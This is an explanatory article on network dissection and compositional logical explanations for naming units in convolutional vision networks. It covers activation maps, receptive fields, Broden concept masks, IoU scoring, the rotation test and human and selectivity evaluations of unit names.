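# Naming individual units in vision networks: network dissection and compositional logical explanations

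## What does it mean to name a unit in a vision network?

Network dissection is a method for attaching a word, such as "lamp" or "grass", to a single unit, or component, of a neural network that processes images. The network's weights, the constants in its arithmetic, are learned from example photographs, so nobody knows in advance what any one unit will respond to. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compares the places in a photograph where a unit is active with regions that people have already outlined and labelled, then gives the unit the label that fits best. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) uses the same comparison but replaces the single word with a small logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which picks out water of any colour except blue. Both methods belong to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that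 tries to explain what happens inside trained networks.

### Units, activation maps and receptive fields

Both methods were developed mainly for convolutional networks, which were for years the standard design for recognising images. Such a network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for the brightness of red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides small windows of weights, known as filters, across the grid. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the window by the filter's weights and adds up the products. Most networks then replace negative totals with zero.

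On a greyscale image, a 3 by 3 filter might have weights of +1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and −1 in the right. Over a patch with brightness 9 on its left side and 1 on its right, the weighted sum is 27 − 3 = 24. Over an evenly lit patch it is 0. The filter therefore responds to vertical edges that are brighter on the left, and it does so anywhere in the image because the same weights are applied at every position.

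A convolutional unit is one channel of a layer. It has one filter, which slides across each image and produces a grid of numbers called an activation map. Papers also call a unit a "neuron" or a "filter". Researchers say that a unit fires where its map holds a large number. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier on which much of this work began, has 96 units in its first convolutional layer and 256 in its fifth and last.

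Only the first layer takes pixels as input. Each later layer takes the maps produced by the layer before it, so its units can respond to things that no small filter could detect from raw brightness. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the weights inside InceptionV1, a classifier also known as GoogLeNet, and saw how its units combine wheels and windows into a car, or eyes, snout and fur into a dog's head.

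Maps in deep layers are coarse because filters often move several pixels at a time, a distance called the stride, and pooling layers shrink the grid further by keeping only the largest value in each small block. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time, which gives maps of 55 by 55 numbers. By the third layer, after two rounds of pooling, the maps are 13 by 13. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives an overall stride of 32 pixels for ResNet-50, a later and much deeper network, so a photograph 224 pixels wide becomes a grid of 7 by 7. Each number in that grid stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels. A unit at that depth can register something in the lower left of the picture, but its map is too coarse to show the thing's outline.

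The receptive field of a location in a map is the part of the photograph that can influence the number there. It grows with depth. In AlexNet, a location in the first layer has a receptive field 11 pixels wide. The pooling layer above it takes input from three neighbouring locations across, spaced 4 pixels apart, so its receptive field is 11 + 4 + 4 = 19 pixels wide. By the last pooling layer, the width is 195 pixels. In ResNet-50 it is 483, which is wider than a 224-pixel photograph.

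These are upper limits. Araujo and colleagues note that pixels near the centre of a receptive field have more paths to the output and so affect it more. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) took the images that activated a unit most, covered each one with a small patch at about 5,000 different positions, and recorded how much the unit's response changed. In AlexNet's last pooling layer, the region that mattered was on average about 72 pixels across, compared with the theoretical 195. That is still much larger than one grid cell, so a high value in a deep map is evidence about the area around its cell, and a unit that responds to lamps may well also be active over part of the wall behind one.

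### Masks

To label a lamp in a photograph, an annotator marks every pixel that belongs to it. The result is a segmentation mask, which records a yes or no for every pixel. A table in the same photograph gets its own mask. Masks can overlap. In the labelled images that Bau and colleagues assembled, a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

In this literature, a concept is a word together with the pixels labelled with it. A probe dataset is a collection of images with such labels that researchers use to examine a trained network. It is usually not the dataset the network was trained on. For example, researchers can use images with labelled lamps to examine a network trained only to tell bedrooms from kitchens. Bau and colleagues built a probe dataset called Broden, which has 1,197 concepts, ranging from whole scenes to colours.

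A unit can supply a mask too. Network dissection enlarges the unit's coarse map to the size of the photograph and marks every pixel where the value exceeds some threshold. It then compares this mask with the annotator's mask of the lamp by dividing the number of pixels in both masks by the number in at least one, a ratio known as intersection over union. The ratio is high when the masks share many pixels and few pixels fall in only one of them. Measuring only how much of the lamp the unit covers would be a poor test, since a unit that fired over the entire photograph would cover the lamp perfectly.

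### Naming by hand, and what replaced it

Before 2017, people named the units. The clearest case is a study by Zhou and colleagues, which compared two AlexNet networks, one trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 object categories and the other on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the 60 images that activated the unit most, cropped to the region responsible. They described the common theme in a word or phrase, marked the images that did not fit, and sorted the theme into one of six levels, from simple lines and colours to whole scenes. Workers chose their own words because a list might have steered them. To guard against random clicking, the study included three planted images that a careful worker had to reject.

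A unit's precision was the share of its images that fitted the workers' phrase, and about 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. According to the workers' phrases, 15 of the 256 units in the last layer of the scene network responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, with each lamp unit favouring a different type of lamp. Another 115 matched no object. The network had been given no object labels, and the discovery that some of its units matched objects anyway was what first made units seem worth naming.

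But the 60 images that excite a unit most show only a small part of its behaviour. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) describe a unit from one of AlexNet's later layers, where each unit produces a single number per photograph instead of a map. Of the 60 photographs that excited this unit most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, well above the 75% threshold. The set contained 1,241 Monarch photographs, however. The other 1,182 were outside the top 60, and 72 of them produced an activation of exactly zero.

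Hand naming also takes a lot of labour. The five layers that the workers labelled contain 1,376 units, which at 60 images each comes to more than 80,000 judgements for one rater and one network. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) say in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that human evaluation does not scale to networks such as ResNet. ResNet-18, a small member of that family, has 512 units in its final convolutional layer alone. They also wanted to compare more than two dozen networks with different designs and training, each of which would have needed its own labelling. If raters use free phrases, someone also has to translate them into a common vocabulary before anyone can count how many units detect each concept.

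People disagree about what a unit detects. Three raters described each unit independently. When they agreed, the most common description became the unit's name, and when they didn't, the description with the highest confidence score did. This rule doesn't establish which rater was right, and that can be hard to do. For example, a human rater called one unit in AlexNet's fourth layer "horizontal lines", and network dissection later called it "crosswalk". A crosswalk is a set of lines, so both labels can be true of the same image patches. Only images of lines that aren't crosswalks could show which label fits better, and the images that activate the unit most strongly may not include any.

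Network dissection names units without a human rater. People still draw the masks, but only once per probe dataset rather than for each network. Each unit's name is then determined by counting pixels, so anyone who repeats the count gets the same answer. However, every name must come from the list of labeled concepts.

A single word can leave out part of what a unit does. Mu and Andreas note that a unit might respond reliably to dogs without being only a dog detector, so they search for a logical formula that describes more of its behavior. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) still uses the same logical connectives but applies them to masks drawn by a model instead of by people.

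Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, are the hardest to name with one word. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs, and they find no subtle feature that the cats and cars share.

### Three claims in one name

"Unit 13 detects lamps" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the places where the unit fires overlap with lamps, or that the unit fires for lamps and nothing else. It can also mean that the network uses the unit's response to lamps, for instance to classify a room as a bedroom. Network dissection measures only the overlap, and only on one set of images.

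A unit can respond to a concept without responding only to that concept. Gale and colleagues took the units with the highest network dissection scores for "bus" in three networks and tested them on ImageNet, a collection of object photographs used to train many classifiers. On average, buses activated these units more than other things did. Yet none of the three reached the 75% precision bar from the hand-naming work, and the first scored zero because none of the 60 photographs that activated it most was labelled as a bus. Three units are a small sample, and the test is somewhat harsh, because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so a bus in the background of a street scene would not count. This probably explains part of the zero score, but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

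Gale and colleagues concede that how exclusive a unit must be to count as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. Under one modest standard they discuss, there must be some threshold at which the unit catches more than half of the category, with more hits than false alarms. A unit can have a respectable overlap score and still fall well short of this standard.

A unit can have an accurate name even if the network barely uses it. For example, a unit could match lamps closely while the next layer multiplies its output by weights near zero. Bau and colleagues note that their score does not measure how useful a layer's output is for telling categories apart.

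Evidence about how a network uses a unit has to come from later layers or from intervening on the network. Olah and colleagues argue that certain InceptionV1 units detect curves. Their evidence includes the photographs that excite those units and the fact that later units for circles and spirals draw on them. The other approach is to remove a unit and see which categories the network then recognizes less well. Gale and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing the most selective units tended to hurt recognition of the corresponding categories more than that of others. They accept the result but still reject the label "object detector". In their view, the Monarch unit responds to some unknown feature that is merely more common in Monarchs than in other categories, and that could be enough for its removal to impair recognition of Monarchs.

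## How does network dissection choose a unit's name?

Bau and colleagues test how well a unit outlines each concept in Broden. For lamps, they score the unit's outlines against the ones people drew, and they do the same for grass, wheels, the colour red and every other concept. The unit takes the name of the highest-scoring concept, as long as that score is above a fixed minimum. A layer of 256 units and a list of 1,197 concepts require 306,432 scores.

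Network dissection passes each image through the network once and saves the activation maps. It uses no training, which would change the network's weights, and no backpropagation, which calculates how a change in each weight would change the output. This makes the method fast. The software that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released takes about 40 minutes to process the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. The lack of training also makes the result easier to interpret. If researchers trained a small classifier to find lamps from a unit's activations, a good result might reflect what the classifier had learned. Network dissection fits nothing to the labels, although it does pick the best of 1,197 scores.

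### Broden, the list of possible names

Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, from five existing collections of labelled images. ADE has labels for scenes, objects and parts of objects. Pascal-Context adds more objects, Pascal-Part adds more parts, OpenSurfaces adds materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset adds textures such as "chequered". According to course slides from the University of Cambridge, Broden contains 63,305 images.

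Software generates the colour labels in Broden automatically. It looks up each pixel's mix of red, green and blue in a table of how people use eleven common colour names, and assigns the most probable name. Every pixel therefore has a colour label, while most other labels exist only in images from certain collections.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
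| Scene | 468 | 38 | the whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | outlined pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | outlined pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | outlined pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | the whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | individual pixels |

The concepts in this table add up to 1,376, not 1,197, and neither version of the paper explains the difference of 179. The table probably counts some words more than once because they belong to several categories, while the total counts each word once. The released software allows a label to have several categories, and a word such as "door" could plausibly be both an object in a room and a part of a car. The repeated words are probably among the objects, parts, materials and textures, because the software adds a suffix to scene and colour names that keeps them distinct from other words.

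The five collections had different vocabularies, so Bau and colleagues merged labels that share a synonym and dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top". They excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car", which would also have brought in many things that aren't cars. They also dropped any label with fewer than 10 images.

Because a pixel can carry several labels, it can count toward the scores of several concepts. A unit that fires on the legs of black cats gets separate scores for "cat", "leg" and "black".

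### From activation map to unit mask

Network dissection runs every Broden image through the network and records each unit's activation map, which Bau and colleagues write as $A_k(x)$ for unit $k$ and image $x$. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, each map has 13 by 13 locations, so the 63,305 images give each unit about 10.7 million activation values.

The next step is to decide which of these values count as firing. For each unit, Bau and colleagues choose the activation threshold $T_k$ so that

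$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Here $a_k$ is the unit's activation at a location, and the probability is taken over every location in every image, so 0.5 per cent of the unit's values are above $T_k$. For the AlexNet unit, that is about 53,500 of its 10.7 million values.

Each unit needs its own threshold because activation values differ in scale from unit to unit. One unit's values might rarely exceed 2 while another's often reach 50, so a single threshold would leave the first almost never active or the second active almost everywhere. Separate thresholds make all units active at about the same share of locations.

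A unit's threshold is the same for every image, so its firing need not be spread evenly across them. A 13 by 13 map has 169 locations, and 0.5 per cent of that is less than one. A unit that fires at six locations around a lamp therefore has to stay below its threshold in several other images to keep the average at 0.5 per cent. A unit that responds to something rare will not fire on most Broden images.

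The software then enlarges the map to the size of the concept masks by bilinear interpolation. It places each number in the map at the centre of that location's receptive field and fills in the pixels between by weighted averaging. For example, four neighbouring locations might hold 8 and 4 in the upper row and 2 and 0 in the lower row. For a pixel a quarter of the way across and halfway down, interpolating across gives 7 in the upper row and 1.5 in the lower row. The pixel's value is halfway between these, 4.25.

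The unit mask, $M_k(x)$, contains every pixel where the enlarged map, $S_k(x)$, is at least the threshold $T_k$. The pixel in the example would be in the mask with a threshold of 4 but not with a threshold of 5.

The mask may not cover exactly 0.5 per cent of pixels, because Bau and colleagues set the threshold on the coarse map and apply it to the enlarged one. If one location is barely above the threshold and its neighbours are near zero, the interpolated values fall below the threshold within a few pixels, and the mask is a small spot. If the location's value is far above the threshold, the mask can spread well into the neighbouring locations.

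CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a later and faster version of the software, gives slightly different scores because it enlarges the activation maps differently. This shouldn't change a unit's name when its best concept scores far above the rest, but it could when the top two scores are close.

### The score

The score compares the unit mask with the concept mask $L_c(x)$, the set of pixels in image $x$ with the label $c$:

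$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The bars count the pixels in a set. The symbol $\cap$ gives the pixels in both masks, $\cup$ gives those in at least one, and $\sum_x$ adds the counts over images. The result ranges from 0, for masks that never overlap, to 1, for masks that are identical in every image.

The software calculates the size of the union by adding the sizes of the unit mask and the concept mask, then subtracting their overlap, which the sum counts twice.

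The score sums the intersections and the unions over all images before dividing, so it can differ from the average of the per-image scores. For example, a unit might fire on 300 pixels of one photograph where a lamp also covers 300 pixels, with 200 pixels in both. The IoU for that photograph is 200/400 = 0.5. In another photograph, a distant lamp covers 10 pixels and the unit doesn't fire, so the IoU is 0. The average of the two is 0.25, but the pooled score is 200/410 = 0.49. Missing a tiny lamp barely lowers the pooled score, and large lamps mostly determine it. The score also falls if the unit fires in a photograph with no lamp, because those pixels add to the denominator but not the numerator.

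For a concept $c$, Bau and colleagues add up pixels only over images that have at least one label from the same category as $c$. "Lamp" is an object, so its sums exclude every image without an object label.

Network dissection scores a unit against a concept only on images labelled for that concept's category, because Broden combines collections with different kinds of labels. An image from the Describable Textures Dataset might show a lampshade, but its only labels are for texture and colour. If the unit fires on the lampshade, it may be correctly detecting an unlabelled lamp. Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 pixels, 400 of them in images without object labels. "Lamp" covers 500 pixels, and the unit fires on 300 of those. Counting every image would give a score of 300/(1,000 + 500 − 300) = 0.25. Excluding the 400 pixels raises the score to 300/(600 + 500 − 300) = 0.375.

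This correction seems sensible, but it means that a unit's scores for different categories come from different sets of images. Colour scores use all of Broden, while texture scores use at most about 6,600 images (47 concepts with an average of 140 images each), roughly a tenth of the total. A unit could score well for "striped" while firing on many kinds of unstriped things in the other nine tenths, because its behaviour there doesn't affect the texture score. The method then compares this score directly with the unit's score for "grass" or "red" to choose the name.

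The rule also includes or excludes only whole images. If an annotator outlined a cabinet's drawers in a photograph but not the wheels of a trolley, the photograph still counts towards "wheel" because it has a part label. A unit that fires on the trolley's wheels therefore scores lower for "wheel". Bau and colleagues considered leaving out individual pixels that have no label in the relevant category, but did not adopt this because, according to a comment in their released software, it "does not work that well".

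A word can belong to several categories, so the software assigns each word a primary category, the one in which the word covers the most area. It then uses only the images with labels from that category.

### Why a unit that fires mostly on ceilings can be a "lamp" unit

To see how the score behaves, suppose the probe dataset has only 100,000 pixels and we skip the enlargement step. A unit fires on 500 of those pixels, or 0.5 per cent. "Lamp" and "ceiling" are both objects, so the same images count for both.

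| | Lamp | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels with the label | 400 | 10,000 |
| Of these, pixels where the unit fires | 120 | 300 |
| Share of the unit's firing | 24% | 60% |
| Share of the concept's pixels | 30% | 3% |
| Pixels in either mask | 400 + 500 − 120 = 780 | 10,000 + 500 − 300 = 10,200 |
| IoU | 120/780 = 0.154 | 300/10,200 = 0.029 |

Network dissection names the unit "lamp", though it fires on two and a half times as many ceiling pixels as lamp pixels. "Ceiling" scores below the minimum of 0.04.

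The difference comes from the pixels that the unit misses. IoU falls both when the unit fires outside the concept and when it misses part of the concept. For "lamp", the unit fires on 380 pixels outside the concept and misses 280 inside it. For "ceiling", it fires on only 200 pixels outside but misses 9,700 inside, and those 9,700 make up nearly all of the union, the denominator of IoU.

The unit's score for "ceiling" could hardly be higher. If all 500 of its firing pixels were on ceilings, the score would be 500/10,000 = 0.05, a third of its score for "lamp". The highest possible IoU for two masks is the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger, so a concept that covers much more or much less area than the unit mask can't score well wherever the unit fires. In this example, the unit would need 404 of its 500 firing pixels on ceilings to pass the minimum for "ceiling", but only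 35 on lamps to pass it for "lamp". The choice of 0.5 per cent sets the size of the unit mask, so a different choice would change these scores.

There is still a good case for the name "lamp". Ceilings cover a tenth of all pixels, so a unit that fired on 500 random pixels would hit about 50 ceiling pixels and 2 lamp pixels. The actual unit hits 300 ceiling pixels, 6 times the chance level, and 120 lamp pixels, 60 times the chance level. Without the penalty for missed pixels, the method would choose the concept with the largest share of the unit's firing, and would tend to name units after whatever covers the most area.

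There is no lamp at 76 per cent of the pixels where the "lamp unit" fires. The unit might respond only to lamps, with its activation spilling over onto the ceilings they hang from, or it might respond to bright patches on ceilings, which lamps happen to cause. Both kinds of unit could produce exactly the same counts, and therefore the same IoU. Distinguishing them would require images of lamps away from ceilings and of bright ceilings without visible lamps.

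Real scores are often no higher than the one in the example. The project page by Bau and colleagues highlights 30 units from three networks trained to classify scenes. The units have names such as "dog", "train" and "plant", and their scores run from 0.058 to 0.293. Even for the highest-scoring unit, fewer than a third of the pixels covered by either mask are covered by both. The scores must be low partly because a smooth blob from a map of 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 locations can't follow the outline of a dog, however reliably the unit responds to dogs.

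### One name per unit

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept is above 0.04. A unit can pass this cutoff for several concepts, but they report only the one with the highest score. A unit that passes it for no concept gets no name. Such a unit may respond to nothing a person would recognise, or Broden may just lack a label for what it responds to.

Network dissection names a unit after its top-scoring concept only, so the name leaves out any other concepts that pass the cutoff. Suppose annotators had also outlined light bulbs in the toy dataset, that bulbs cover 100 pixels, and that the unit fires on 60 of them. The IoU for "bulb" is 60/(100 + 500 − 60) = 0.111, well above the cutoff, but the unit is still named "lamp". The omission matters little here because bulbs are parts of lamps, but it matters more when the concepts are separate things.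 For example, Bau and colleagues mention that unit 225 in GoogLeNet fires on both horses and dogs, and a single word from the list can cover only one of them.

For each unit, the software finds the best concept in each of the six categories and uses the best of those six as the name. Its output file lists all six, with the pixel counts behind each score, so a reader can see that a "lamp" unit also has a fair overlap with "yellow". If a unit matches both horses and dogs, the file lists only the better match, because both are objects.

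Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by counting its unique detectors, the number of different concepts that at least one unit in the layer detects. This count can be smaller than the number of named units. For example, MIT CSAIL's results page *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* covers a fifth convolutional layer with 256 units, the same number as in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Of these, 102 units score at least 0.04 and have names, and the other 154 have no name. The 102 named units share 64 concepts. Six are named "grass", with scores from 0.13 down to 0.04, five "tree", four "road" and three "water". Those 18 units add four to the count of unique detectors.

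Counting concepts instead of units means that extra copies of one detector don't raise a layer's count. But the count treats all six grass units as interchangeable, even though one might respond to lawns and another to tall meadow grass. Broden can't distinguish the two if it has only one word for both. Each unit has at most one name, so the count can't exceed the number of units, and a layer with 512 units can have more unique detectors than a layer with 256.

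A sample plotting script in the released software counts concepts differently from the paper, which complicates comparisons of published counts. The paper's definition counts only each unit's top concept, while the script counts each category separately. If a unit scores 0.15 for "lamp" and 0.05 for "yellow", the script adds "lamp" to the objects and "yellow" to the colours. Its total over all categories can therefore be larger than the paper's definition would give for the same layer.

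## What did network dissection find, and do people agree with its names?

In 2017, Bau and colleagues compared networks by their number of unique detectors. They dissected AlexNet, three deeper image classifiers (VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152), and a range of AlexNets trained in different ways. These designs date from 2012 to 2015, so the rankings below may not hold for newer networks.

### Layers, designs and training

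In AlexNet, detectors in the first two convolutional layers mostly match colours and textures, while object and part detectors are most common in the fifth. The longer version of the study, by Zhou and colleagues, gives counts for an AlexNet trained on scenes, covering only the units that people could describe. Of the 57 such units in the first layer, 36 respond to colours, 19 to textures and 2 to objects. Object detectors already make up 109 of the 247 describable units in the third layer. In the fifth, 114 of 194 respond to objects and only 35 to colours or textures. Receptive field size probably explains much of the trend, since a first-layer unit covers a patch only 11 pixels wide, which is too small to contain an object such as a horse.

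Among the four designs, ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later added DenseNet-161, which came second. Bau and colleagues suggest that depth helps, but depth alone can't explain this order, because GoogLeNet has more layers than VGG-16.

The width of a layer also matters. ResNet-152 has 2,048 units in its last convolutional layer and AlexNet has 256, and Zhou and colleagues concede that their count of unique detectors may favour large networks. When they divided the count by the number of units, VGG-16 came first. They also tripled AlexNet's fifth layer to 768 units and removed the fully connected layers above it. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, but the layer gained many more unique detectors. Widening it further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, added few new concepts. Because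 the experiment also removed the fully connected layers, the gain may not be due to width alone.

Networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, had more unique detectors than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet, even though only the ImageNet networks had object labels. One explanation, from Zhou and colleagues' 2014 hand-naming study, is that scenes consist of objects, so a network that has to recognise kitchens benefits from detecting stoves. Part of the gap may also come from Broden's vocabulary, which has no separate labels for the many dog breeds in ImageNet.

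When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on Places, 139 of the 256 units in the fifth layer kept their concept and 117 changed. One unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. The new concepts mostly resembled the old ones in appearance rather than meaning. Of the 117 changed units, 47 still responded to similar shapes, 31 to similar textures and 18 to similar colours, while only 13 changed to a similar type of object.

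Bau and colleagues also dissected self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as reassembling the shuffled pieces of a photograph. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The details fit the idea that units come to represent whatever the task requires. A network that learned to add colour to colourless images had almost no colour detectors, and one that learned to predict the sound accompanying a picture had some detectors for people and cars. The self-supervised methods date from 2015 to 2017, so these results may not hold for newer ones.

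More surprisingly, batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, sharply reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet while slightly raising its accuracy on scenes, from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. Chance is an unlikely cause, since three AlexNets trained from different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to mix units together. That explanation must be incomplete, because ResNet-152 uses batch normalisation throughout and still had the most unique detectors.

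### The rotation test

The suspicion about mixing came from an experiment by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they compared the images that most excited a single unit with those that most excited a random weighted combination of units. For both handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, the two kinds of set looked equally coherent. They concluded that the meaning lies in a layer's activations as a whole. If so, a unit's name would be no more informative than the name of any random mixture.

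To test this, Bau and colleagues treated the 256 activations at each location in AlexNet's fifth layer, one per unit, as the coordinates of a point. Rotating the axes of this 256-dimensional space gives 256 new coordinates, each a weighted sum of the old ones.

Rotating two units can make one of them harder to name without losing any information. Suppose unit A is 10 on lamps and 0 on grass, while unit B is 0 on lamps and 10 on grass. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with (A + B)/√2 and (B − A)/√2. The first mixture is 7.1 on both lamps and grass, so neither word describes it well. The second is −7.1 on lamps and 7.1 on grass, so it is still a grass detector. No information is lost, because subtracting the second mixture from the first and dividing by √2 gives back A.

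For the real layer, Bau and colleagues filled a 256-by-256 matrix with random numbers, then adjusted it so that its columns were at right angles and had length 1. The resulting random orthogonal matrix, Q, rotates the space without changing distances or angles. Each new coordinate combines all 256 units, with a typical weight of about 1/16.

The rotation leaves the network's predictive power unchanged. If $f(x)$ is the layer's output for image $x$ and $g$ is the rest of the network, then

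$$g(f(x)) = g'(Qf(x)), \quad \text{where } g'(r) = g(Q^{T}r)$$

The matrix $Q^{T}$ reverses the rotation, so the altered network $g'$ gives the same answer as the original for every image. Zhou and colleagues also checked that the upper layers can be trained on a rotated layer. They took an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3 per cent, froze its lower part and retrained its upper part from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9 per cent without the rotation and 51.7 per cent with it.

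However, the rotation reduced the layer's number of unique detectors by 80 per cent. Bau and colleagues also applied partial rotations, $Q^{\alpha}$, with α ranging from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (full rotation), and the number fell gradually as α increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on a network trained on Places and ten times on one trained on ImageNet. Both networks lost detectors, but the Places network lost more, perhaps because it had more to begin with.

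This refutes the claim that any direction in the space is as easy to name as a unit, at least for these networks and Broden's vocabulary. It also suggests that the earlier evidence from Szegedy and colleagues was misleading because they examined only top images, which they acknowledged leaves a direction's behaviour on other images unexplained. Zhou and colleagues found a mixture of units whose top images consistently showed heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single head unit.

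The units match concepts much better than random directions do, but random directions are a weak baseline. If only a few directions match concepts well, a random rotation will almost always miss them, whether or not those directions are the units. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, searched for a good rotation instead. They reasoned that a single location can't show a car, a plane and the sky at once, so a useful set of directions should have only a few active at each location. Their method learns such a set without labels, then uses Broden to name the directions. On their extended versions of the unique-detector count, the learned directions scored higher than the units in the last layers of several networks.

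### Why units might be special

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, offer a reason why units could matter more than mixtures. ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, acts on each unit separately. If two units have the values 3 and −2, ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. Doubling both values gives 6 and 0 whether it is done before or after ReLU. Swapping the values also gives the same result before or after ReLU.

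Rotating before ReLU gives a different result from rotating after it. Rotating 3 and −2 by 45 degrees gives 0.7 and −3.5, which ReLU turns into 0.7 and 0. Applying ReLU first and then rotating gives 2.1 and −2.1. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the only invertible linear changes with an exact equivalent after ReLU are those that reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. ReLU therefore gives the unit axes a special role. The proof predicts that units should lose their advantage in a layer without ReLU, but it doesn't establish that training will put concepts on the unit axes.

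They tested this prediction with network dissection on three networks trained on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the share of nameable units fell as the rotation increased, as in AlexNet. They then trained a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the output of each residual block, a group of layers whose input is added back to its output. Rotation left the share about the same in this network, which still reached 76.1 per cent accuracy, and increased it in ConvNeXt, a 2022 design that also has no activation function at the output of its blocks.

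This is good evidence that the 2017 result depends on the design of the layer, although it comes from only one network of each kind. It doesn't mean that mixtures in the layers without ReLU are easy to name, because those layers had far fewer nameable units before the rotation and so had fewer to lose.

### What people thought of the names

The rotation test relies on network dissection's names being accurate. To find out whether people accept them, Bau and colleagues asked raters on Mechanical Turk about units in every convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet. As a baseline, they used the phrases that people had written for these units in the 2014 study. Raters first judged whether each phrase was valid, and a unit counted as interpretable only if they approved its phrase.

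For each interpretable unit, raters then saw a word or phrase and 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted. They voted on whether the word or phrase described most of the patches. The human-written phrases and network dissection's names appeared in random order, and the raters didn't know which was which.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human-written name judged descriptive | Network dissection's name judged descriptive |
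|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Weighted by the number of units, the averages are about 58 per cent for network dissection and 83 per cent for people. Network dissection did best in the fifth layer and worst in the first. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer result to a shortage of suitable words in Broden.

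The type of concept mattered as much as the layer. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 75 per cent of network dissection's names for object units, against 90 per cent of the human-written ones. For texture units, the figures were 39 and 96 per cent. The small share of Broden's images that count towards texture scores may partly explain network dissection's low figure. For example, people described one fourth-layer unit as detecting windows, while network dissection chose "chequered". In the fifth layer, network dissection did better than people only on scene units, by 86 to 81 per cent, but there were just 21 of these, so the gap is one unit.

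Raters judged names only for the 882 of 1,376 units that people could already describe, so neither column applies to the whole network. In the fifth layer, the 71 per cent figure covers 194 units and amounts to about 138 of the layer's 256 units, or 54 per cent. The selection also favours the human-written names, because each had already passed one vote before the one in the table. A fairer comparison would have put network dissection's names through the same filter, or rated both sets of names for every unit.

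How well people can describe a unit also depends on the pictures they see. Gale and colleagues used a generator network to produce 100 synthetic images that strongly activated each unit, then asked volunteers whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, at least 80 per cent of volunteers said yes for only 4.3 per cent of units in the fifth layer, compared with 59.3 per cent in the output layer, where each unit stands for one category. The fifth-layer figure is far below the 194 of 256 units in the Mechanical Turk study, but Gale's volunteers had to answer no if the images shared only a colour or texture, and the network was trained differently. The synthetic images may also be harder to recognise than photographs.

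### Stricter tests of selectivity

Gale and colleagues also recorded AlexNet's activations for all 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly, not just the most activating images. They examined 233 units in the fifth convolutional layer and several thousand in the two fully connected layers above it, fc6 and fc7. The results depended heavily on the measure they used.

| Measure | What it rewards | Result |
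|---|---|---|
| Precision | A large share of the 60 most activating images belongs to one category | Above 0.9 for 14 of 2,239 units in fc7 |
| Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) | The average activation is much higher for one category than for all other images | Above 0.9 for 1,487 of 2,239 units in fc7 |
| Localist selectivity | Every image of a category activates the unit more than any other image does | No units |
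| Recall at perfect precision | Many images of a category activate the unit more than any image from outside it | At most 0.08 |

CCMAS is the difference between the two averages divided by their sum. It can be high even for a unit with no clear preference, because most images produce an activation near zero in these layers. For example, one unit in fc7 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws.

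Gale and colleagues prefer signal detection measures, which count both misses and false alarms. One of these, informedness, is the share of a category's images that activate a unit above a threshold, plus the share of other images that fall below it, minus 1. The best unit scored 0.91, for Monarch butterflies. Yet they report that over 99 per cent of the images that activated the unit above the threshold that gave this score were not Monarchs.

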